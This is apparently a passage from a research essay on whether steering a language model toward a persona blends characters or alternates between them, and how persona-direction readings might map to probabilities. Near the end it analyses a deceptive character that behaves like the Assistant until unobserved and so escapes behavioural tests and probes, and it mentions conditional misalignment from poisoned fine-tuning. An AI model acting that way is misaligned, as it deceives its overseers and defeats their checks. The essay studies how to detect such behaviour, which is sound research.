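Xiong and colleagues also extracted task vectors (activations that carry the task shown in a prompt's examples) from Llama-3 8B, using prompts with one task and prompts with several. The vectors from mixed prompts lay between those from single-task prompts, at positions that roughly matched the proportions of examples. An activation can therefore lie between two others while the output divides its probability between two distinct answers. Similarly, an intermediate position along a persona direction might wrongly suggest a single intermediate character.

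They then averaged two task vectors and inserted the result while the model processed a new query. This only partly reproduced the effect of a prompt with mixed examples. The model gave some probability to both tasks' answers, but the probabilities followed the proportions less closely, and irrelevant answers became more likely. For translation into German and Italian, irrelevant answers together took a large share of the probability, although the two correct translations were usually still the most likely individual answers. The extra irrelevant answers could come from a blend, or from later layers handling an artificial activation badly.

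After the first token, the model usually continued with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. A mixture would produce this, because the first word of a Spanish number is strong evidence that the answer is in Spanish. But it would also happen if the model blended the tasks at the first token and then continued the number it had started. Two characters might not collapse this way, because a sentence can be partly cruel and partly kind, whereas a number written half in Spanish and half in English is wrong for both tasks.

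### Combining the predictions of two prompts

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about later layers by combining the outputs directly. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, ran a model under two prompts, such as one describing an extrovert and one unrelated to extraversion, and combined the two sets of next-token probabilities at every step. They tried a weighted average and a contrastive rule that adds a multiple of the difference between the two predictions to one of them:

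$$\log p_A + \lambda\,(\log p_A - \log p_B)$$

followed by rescaling. Their printed formula omits the logarithms. Without them, $\lambda$ = 0 would give nearly the same probability to every token in the vocabulary, so they presumably used log-probabilities or scores. With logarithms, $\lambda$ = 0 gives A, $\lambda$ = −1 gives B, and $\lambda$ = −0.5 gives an equal blend.

When the model answered a personality questionnaire, the contrastive rule changed its scores gradually, whereas averaging tended to make them jump between extremes. One would expect this difference from the three-token example, since averaging never makes a compromise more likely than it was under the prompt that favoured it more. Because of the questionnaire results, Yeh and colleagues used the contrastive rule in their later experiments.

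The comparison has three weaknesses. The contrastive tests used values of $\lambda$ from −10 to 0, but if the formula is the one above, only values from −1 to 0 lie between the two prompts. Most of the smooth change would then come from pushing the model far beyond the second prompt, not from blending the two prompts. Averaging also used a fixed weight at every token, so it didn't mix whole answers. Finally, a score that jumps as $\lambda$ changes could mean that the model switches completely at some value, without giving both kinds of answer at any single value.

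Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, explicitly define partial strength as a blend. They fine-tuned small additions to a model's weights, one for each of three behaviours: using laboured analogies, writing in bullet points and using archaic language. Their target for combining the additions is

$$\log q_s = \log p_0 + \sum_k s_k\,(\log p_k - \log p_0)$$

before rescaling, where $p_0$ is the original model's prediction, $p_k$ is its prediction with behaviour $k$ fully on, and $s_k$ is the strength of that behaviour. With one behaviour at half strength, this is an equal blend of $p_0$ and $p_1$. They trained the combined model towards this target, so the blend was their choice and not something they discovered about language models.

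Their behavioural tests switched each addition fully on or off, with no half strengths, but they did test the behaviours in combination. There are seven ways to switch on at least one of the three behaviours, and these give twelve adherence rates because some switch on two or three. If every reply showed only one behaviour, the average rate could not exceed 7/12, or 58%. Allowing for bullet points in a third of ordinary replies would raise the limit to 67%. The merged models averaged 79.9%, so at least some of their replies must have combined behaviours. Steering vectors derived from the same additions averaged only 46.4%, which is compatible with either alternation or combination.

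Developers who combine personas often want a blend. *BILLY* (2025), for instance, averages several persona vectors into one so that a single creative answer will draw on all of their perspectives. But an averaged vector could in principle produce a different persona on each run instead.

### Whether the characters stay the same under steering

A mixture also requires that steering change only how often each character appears. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *PosteriorBench*, although their aim was to find efficient ways of sampling rare behaviours. They drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which gave them many natural examples of behaviours such as swearing, and compared these with replies that showed the same behaviour after steering.

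When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the unsteered model swore in about 6 replies out of 100,000, and most of those replies were attempts at a definition. When the steered model swore, its replies were strings of broken words. The KL divergence of the steered model's profane replies from the unsteered model's was 47 nats. This means that the log-probability of a profane steered reply was on average 47 nats higher under the steered model's distribution of profane replies than under the unsteered model's.

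A difference of that size is far too large to come from a change in prior weights alone. If only the weights in a mixture change, the probability of a reply can't grow by a larger factor than the weight of the character who gained the most. For a factor of $e^{47}$, that character must have started with a weight below one in 10²⁰. Steering much more likely changed what the model wrote, not just which of its existing characters wrote it. Applying the vector at every token can do this even if applying it once changes only the weights, because each application can outweigh the evidence in the text so far.

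This case involves strong steering in a very small model, and swearing is a behaviour rather than a character. Xun and colleagues counted a method as successful only if it produced the behaviour in at least 10% of replies, so they did not study weak steering. But steering also diverged much more than well-chosen prompts did on two behaviours closer to a character's conduct, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body. The replies became more natural when the researchers combined the steered and original predictions for only the first few tokens and then let the original model finish.

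### One peak or two

The most direct test would be to steer a model halfway between two characters, ask it the same question many times and plot the answers to see whether they form two peaks. No published study appears to have done this. The fractions of responses that Lu and colleagues report under steering are consistent with both alternation and a blend. The unstable answers of Costa and Vicente's misaligned models don't settle the question either, because those models had been fine-tuned.

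A question with a numerical answer would work well. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $100 to share with someone else. Suppose a generous character shares $50 on average and a selfish one $10, and each character's answers have a standard deviation of $5. If both distributions are bell-shaped, an equal blend is another bell curve, centred on $30 with the same standard deviation of $5. An equal mixture also averages $30, but it has one peak at $50 and another at $10, and hardly anyone receives $30. Its variance is

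$$s^2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,d^2$$

where $s$ is each character's standard deviation and $d$ is the distance between their averages. Here that gives a standard deviation of about $21. The average alone would be useless for telling the two rules apart. Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak if their averages are less than two standard deviations apart, so the characters also have to differ enough.

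*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) has nearly the right design for distinguishing alternation from a blend. It samples several completions for each game and steering strength, extracts the amount shared in the dictator game, and records the projection on the persona vector for each trial. A histogram of the amounts at each strength would begin to answer the question. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) instead classifies each steered choice as belonging to one end of a behavioural scale, the other end, or neither. These counts can show the balance changing, but a choice between two extremes doesn't let the model give an intermediate answer.

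*PersonaManifold* provides some indirect evidence. It steers models to ten points between two personas and generates at least 20 turns of dialogue at each. For pairs where the straight path departs most from the region that personas normally occupy, the average similarity between replies from the same point was 0.53 to 0.58 with straight-line steering, depending on the model, and 0.66 to 0.72 with steering that followed the curved region. Alternating personas could explain the lower figures. For example, if replies had a similarity of 0.72 within each persona and 0.44 between the two, equal alternation would give 0.58. But less coherent replies would also resemble one another less. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how similar replies are within and between the two personas at full strength.

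Sarfati and colleagues found that straight-line steering made number predictions too spread out, but this result is also ambiguous. Either a mixture of the two number distributions or one broad peak between them would widen the spread. Researchers could use next-token probabilities to check the shape of the whole distribution without drawing samples.

For longer answers, researchers would also have to check whether each reply is consistent. A model that shares $50 in half of its replies and $10 in the rest is alternating between replies. If it argues at length for sharing equally and then gives $10, it may be alternating within a single reply. To separate the effect of steering from the model's tendency to continue a character it has already started to write, they could let the original model finish some of the half-steered replies, as Xun and colleagues did for other purposes.

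## Whether a reading can be converted into a probability

Even if a half-steered model does alternate between the villain and the Assistant, a researcher who measures a projection of 3 on the villain direction still needs a rule for converting that number into the probability of the villain. The rule is linear if the network stores probabilities and logistic if it stores log-odds. Neither rule will be much use if it changes with the layer, the tokens or the texts used to compute the direction.

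### Transformers that store probabilities

The best evidence that a transformer can store probabilities in a readable form comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on text from artificial random processes whose workings they knew completely. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. An observer who knows the process can't see its state but can give each state a probability, and update those probabilities after every token $x$:

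$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of probabilities, and entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The transformer received only the tokens. Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal observer's probabilities for every sequence, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 entries of the final residual stream to those probabilities. The ideal probabilities form a fractal on a triangular plot, and the regression's output reproduced it with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fit was about as good on sequences not used in the regression. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, the regression no longer reproduced the fractal,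 so it does not produce that pattern from arbitrary activations.

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that natural language would need more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could store such probabilities only in compressed form. They did not test whether the network uses the stored probabilities to make its updates.

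Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the experiment closer to real language. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while being steered along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the steering kept the current direction 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. The documents read like ordinary text, but anyone who knows the teacher and the switching rule can calculate the exact probability that each direction is in use at every token. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student model on the documents alone.

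A linear regression from the student's best layer explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's probabilities. The state the regression rated most probable was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the observer. The fit was much poorer for a student trained on unsteered text. So a transformer can infer a hidden variable from natural-looking text and hold something like a posterior over it, but the regression left about half of the variance unexplained, which is a lot for measuring a weight.

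No one built known hidden states into the training text of a commercial model, so researchers have to find a candidate shape first and then work out which states it represents. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of latents whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Each corner would stand for certainty about one state, and a point's position would give the probabilities of the states. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position predicted next-token probabilities better than any single latent did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed that test. However, the candidates seemed to represent features such as grammatical person and formality rather than characters, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

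Levinson did not look for shapes with only two corners, because these are lines, which can't be distinguished from ordinary linear features. A single persona direction is also a line, so its geometry isn't enough to determine whether it represents the probability of a villain or the degree of a trait.

### Rare characters and the choice of scale

Probabilities and log-odds differ most near the ends of the scale.

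| Weight | Rise in weight from the row above | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 0 | – |
| 90% | 40 points | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 9 points | 4.60 | 2.40 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 6.91 | 2.31 |

The same spacing holds in reverse for 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the range where a developer would look for a villain. A mean squared error of 0.0004 corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points, which for a probability code is too large to distinguish a villain at 0.1% from one at 1%. In log-odds, these are as far apart as 50% and about 90%, so the early rise of latent #10 fits a log-odds code better. Between 20% and 80%, log-odds are almost linear in probability, so the two codes would be hard to distinguish in an experiment confined to that range.

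One argument for expecting log-odds comes from the architecture. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) points out that evidence adds up in log-likelihood ratios and that the residual stream also works by addition, so a transformer could accumulate evidence by adding to the stream. However, the paper assumes that the ratio is already in the stream. In addition, the stream sums the outputs of layers at one token, whereas evidence arrives over many tokens, and the network has to gather it with attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

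In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. Each group had one token for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. If an effect matches its cause 80% of the time, one effect token gives log-odds of 1.39 for the cause, a probability of 80%, and two that agree give 2.77, or 94%. The models came reasonably close to Bayes' rule, even for a vocabulary in which they had never been trained to infer the cause from both effects.

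Midway through these networks, however, one coordinate showed only which value of the cause the evidence favoured. A likely reason is that attention takes weighted averages, and the average of two equal pieces of evidence is the same as one of them. The final normalisation step then used the number of tokens seen to turn the coordinate into an approximate posterior. A projection taken midway might therefore be the same for a probability of 80% as for one of 94%, although the model's output correctly distinguished the two.

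*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains that, at the very end of the network, the log-odds between any two tokens are exactly linear in the normalised activation, while the probability of a single token is not. However, the log-odds are not linear in a character's share of a mixture. In the earlier example, character A gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and B gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. If A's share is 1%, the log-odds of the first token against the third are −3.9, on a scale from −4.5 for B alone to 4.5 for A alone. Converting that value to a share in proportion gives 7%, seven times the true figure.

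Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe a quantity that does better. Each token $z$ has an output vector $g_z$, and the model's predictions give these vectors an average,

$$\phi = \sum_z p(z)\, g_z$$

Park and colleagues compared two ways to find a midpoint between a context that calls for "Paris" and one that calls for "Berlin". Averaging the activations favoured words that suit both contexts, such as "the", and suppressed the two cities, as a blend does. Averaging $\phi$ corresponds to a mixture and kept both cities probable. In a mixture, $\phi$ is also linear in the weight, because the average under a mixture is the weighted average of its components' averages. In the three-token example, the difference between the favourites' probabilities is a projection of $\phi$. It runs from −0.89 to 0.89 and, when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 1%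 at a weight of 1%. However, a researcher needs both characters' predictions in the same context to set this scale, and must set it separately for each context.

### Rival characters and separate traits

If the directions for a villain and a pirate are at right angles, both readings can rise together, even though the probabilities of mutually exclusive characters cannot total more than 100%. Suppose each reading is the log-odds of that character against everything else, and both readings equal 1. The logistic function then gives each character a probability of 73%, for an impossible total of 146%.

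Readings for separate traits could each be converted into a probability, even if those probabilities add up to more than one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five parallel hidden processes, each contributing to every token. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process at right angles to the others. The probabilities then sum to one within each subspace. If a language model represents malice and piracy as separate factors, it can assign 90% probability to each.

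The angle between two directions is a poor guide to which case applies. If $K$ rival characters are equally spaced, the directions to any two of them from their common centre have a cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$. This is −0.5 for three characters, but for the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues studied it would be about −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish the angle from a right angle.

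Two persona readings can rise together even in a true mixture, if both directions use the Assistant for comparison. Suppose the activations for the Assistant, a villain and a pirate are unit vectors at right angles, and the model's activation is their average, weighted by each character's share. The dot product with "villain minus Assistant" is then the villain's weight minus the Assistant's, and the pirate reading works the same way. If the Assistant's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the villain's rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while the pirate's stays at 0.1, the villain reading goes from −0.7 to −0.3 and the pirate reading from −0.7 to −0.5. The pirate reading rises only because the Assistant's weight fell. A researcher can recover all three weights from the two readings by assuming that the weights sum to one, but the readings then can't be used to test that assumption.

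*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes this assumption in an experiment on three personas. The context contains first-person statements that one of the personas would make, and the model's activation is fitted as a combination of three persona vectors with coefficients that sum to one. By the end of the context, the correct persona's coefficient averaged 0.96. This is weak evidence that the coefficients are posterior probabilities. Each persona vector is the average activation after 128 such statements, so a long context of the same kind should produce an activation near that vector under almost any encoding of probability. The coefficients earlier in the context would be more informative, but as the paper acknowledges, a pre-trained model has no known prior and no exact posterior to compare them with.

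A network may also represent mixture weights outside a projection. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) constructs a transformer in which the estimated mixture weights appear as attention weights, which automatically sum to one. Someone who looked only for a direction in the residual stream could miss them.

### How the method changes the number

Researchers usually measure a persona direction at one layer, but a low reading there doesn't mean that the network lacks the information. Shai and colleagues' other process, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 states of belief, many of which predict the same next token. Shai and colleagues could not read these beliefs well from any single layer, but they could from all the layers combined.

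A rule that works over one range may fail over another. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the mean of a list of numbers from a model's activations. A classifier trained to separate means of 300 and 350 became less accurate the further the numbers were from that range, because the activations followed a curve. Likewise, a rule fitted to villain weights between 50% and 90% could be wrong at 1%.

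Researchers also choose which tokens to use. Bigelow and colleagues took the activation at the final token of each text, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged over the whole reply. In a mixture of characters, these are different quantities, because each sentence of the reply is evidence about which character is writing and so changes the weights. Suppose the villain is writing and starts with a weight of 10%, and each sentence is ten times as likely under the villain as under the Assistant. The villain's weight is 53% after one sentence and 92% after two. The average of the three weights is about half, which is neither the starting weight nor the final one, and a longer reply would have a higher average.

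Averaging can also create patterns. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each of the eight planted states, and the averages formed a ring in the right order. But the student's activations carry traces of the previous state for a few tokens after each change, and that state was always a neighbour on the ring, so these traces alone could have produced the ring. With only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main components. A weaker form remained, in that the true ordering of the states still fitted the averages best out of all 2,520 possible orderings. A persona average taken from conversations in which one character tends to follow another could contain similar traces.

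The probability depends on which characters the villain is compared with. Suppose the villain has a weight of 2%, the Assistant 18% and other characters 80%. The villain's odds against the Assistant alone are 1 to 9, which converts to 10%. Its odds against all other characters, including the Assistant, are 2 to 98, which converts to 2%. Both figures are right, but someone who calibrated a reading against the Assistant alone and reported it as the villain's share of the total weight would overstate that share fivefold.

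Different prompts give different directions even for the same behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in February 2026, Joschka Braun compared seven kinds of prompt for making steering vectors. The vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Each vector would therefore need its own rule for converting readings into probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues also found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples steered less strongly than vectors of the same length computed from a single question.

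Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences behind the vector pointed in similar directions. When they point in different directions, Braun suspects that the behaviour does not correspond to one straight direction. A single rule for converting readings into probabilities would then average over cases that have little in common. An unreliable steering vector might still give a usable reading, since steering and reading are separate uses of a direction, but someone would have to test this.

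### Characters that appear only in some contexts

Suppose one model gives a villain a weight of 90% in 1% of contexts and 0.1% in the rest, while a second model gives the villain a weight of 1% in every context.

| | Villain in rare contexts | Villain at a constant weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in 1% of contexts | 90% | 1% |
| Weight in the other 99% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average weight | 1.0% | 1.0% |
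| Average log-odds | −6.8 | −4.6 |
| Average log-odds, converted to a weight | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The average weight is about the same for both models, though a user in one of the rare contexts would meet the villain nine times out of ten with the first model and one time in a hundred with the second. The average log-odds differ, but they wrongly make the model with the dangerous contexts look about nine times safer. The rare contexts raise its average log-odds only 0.09 above the −6.9 of a model with the villain at 0.1% everywhere, and a change of prompts could easily hide that difference.

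Looking at the highest readings instead of the average would help if the test includes a context of the right kind. If about 1% of contexts are of that kind, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none. If the trigger occurs in one conversation in a million, a random sample of that size would almost certainly miss it. This kind of case is realistic, since Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment, such as bad answers about fishing trips after training on poisonous fish recipes.

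If the model is a mixture of characters, raising the villain's weight from 0.1% to 90% multiplies its odds by about 9,000, so the trigger would have to be about 9,000 times as likely in the villain's conversations as in the Assistant's. If the model instead has a single Assistant that behaves badly when the subject is fish, that character's weight is near 100% in every context, even when the villain reading is low.

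A deceptive character is a harder case, because its weight might not be low either. Suppose a deceiver has a weight of 20% and writes exactly as the Assistant would until it concludes that nobody is checking. Ordinary sentences are then equally likely under both characters, so no amount of ordinary conversation changes the odds between them, and behavioural tests don't detect the deceiver. A villain direction may miss it too, because researchers compute the direction from openly villainous characters, and a deceiver in ordinary conversation doesn't write like one.

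The Random-Random-XOR result gives some reason to expect a trace of the deceiver inside the network, since that transformer preserved distinctions that didn't affect the next token. But it preserved them because they affected tokens a few steps later. Training would favor a similar trace in a language model only if the training text includes deceivers who eventually reveal themselves. Even then, the trace may be spread across several layers and lie along a direction that nobody has computed. A low average reading is therefore good evidence only against an open villain who is active in most of the contexts tested.

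### A calibration experiment

The direct way to find a conversion rule is to build a model in which the correct probability is known. No published study appears to have done this for a persona direction, so what follows is a proposal, though parts of it have been carried out. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses toy data from two sources in known proportions, such as two biased coins, where the model has to work out from the context which source it is reading. Jerpelea's study comes closest, but its eight states were deliberately meaningless, not characters, and its regression was fitted to the true probabilities, which researchers don't know when they find persona directions.

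Researchers could train one small model on the Assistant's text and another on the villain's, on the same subjects. They would sample documents from both, 90% from the Assistant and 10% from the villain, and train a third model on the combined set. For any context $x$, the true log-odds of the villain are

$$\log\frac{w_V(x)}{w_A(x)} = \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} + \log\frac{p_V(x)}{p_A(x)}$$

where $p_V(x)$ and $p_A(x)$ are the probabilities that the two component models give to the context. Sampling the documents from the component models is what makes this exact. If the documents came from human writers instead, the component models would only approximate the two characters, and an error of 0.01 nats per token would grow to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

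The characters shouldn't be too different. If the first sentence reveals the villain, the posterior is almost zero or one in nearly every context, which leaves few intermediate values to calibrate. Jerpelea's planted variable supplied 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. At that rate, the posterior would take about 44 to 88 tokens to rise from 10% to 90%, which leaves plenty of intermediate contexts.

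Next, the researchers would compute an ordinary difference-of-means direction in the third model, record the projections on half of the contexts and fit a rule that converts them into weights. They need not assume a straight line or a logistic curve. *Stories in Space*, by Bigelow and colleagues, used isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing curve that best fits the data, to put its classifiers' readings of emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. The target here would be the true posterior, rather than the model's own rating of a story as in that paper. The rule would then have to predict the posterior in the other half of the contexts, on subjects not used in the fit.

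Adding a neutral header to half of the training documents would separate the views more sharply, if the villain wrote only 1% of those documents instead of 10%. Adding the header to a text would then lower the villain's log-odds by 2.4 without changing the character's words. A posterior of 50% would drop to 8%, and a posterior of 99% would drop to 90%.

If the projection measures log-odds, the header should lower it by the same amount for both texts. If it measures probability, the header should lower it more than four times as much for the first text as for the second. If the projection is a position in a space of traits, it should depend on how villainous the writing is and hardly change with the header. It should also be high for an Assistant document that quotes a villain at length, even when the true posterior is low. If a regression trained on the true posterior succeeds and the difference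 of means fails, the network contains a weight for the character, but the persona direction doesn't measure it.

The view that no single character is being weighted is compatible with a weight in a model deliberately trained on two fixed characters. But if researchers then fine-tune that model on narrowly bad advice, this view predicts that no weighting of the two original characters will reproduce its new replies, and that the conversion rule will stop working. If fine-tuning instead only changes the weights, one new prior should account for the replies on every subject, and the old rule should still give the right posterior.
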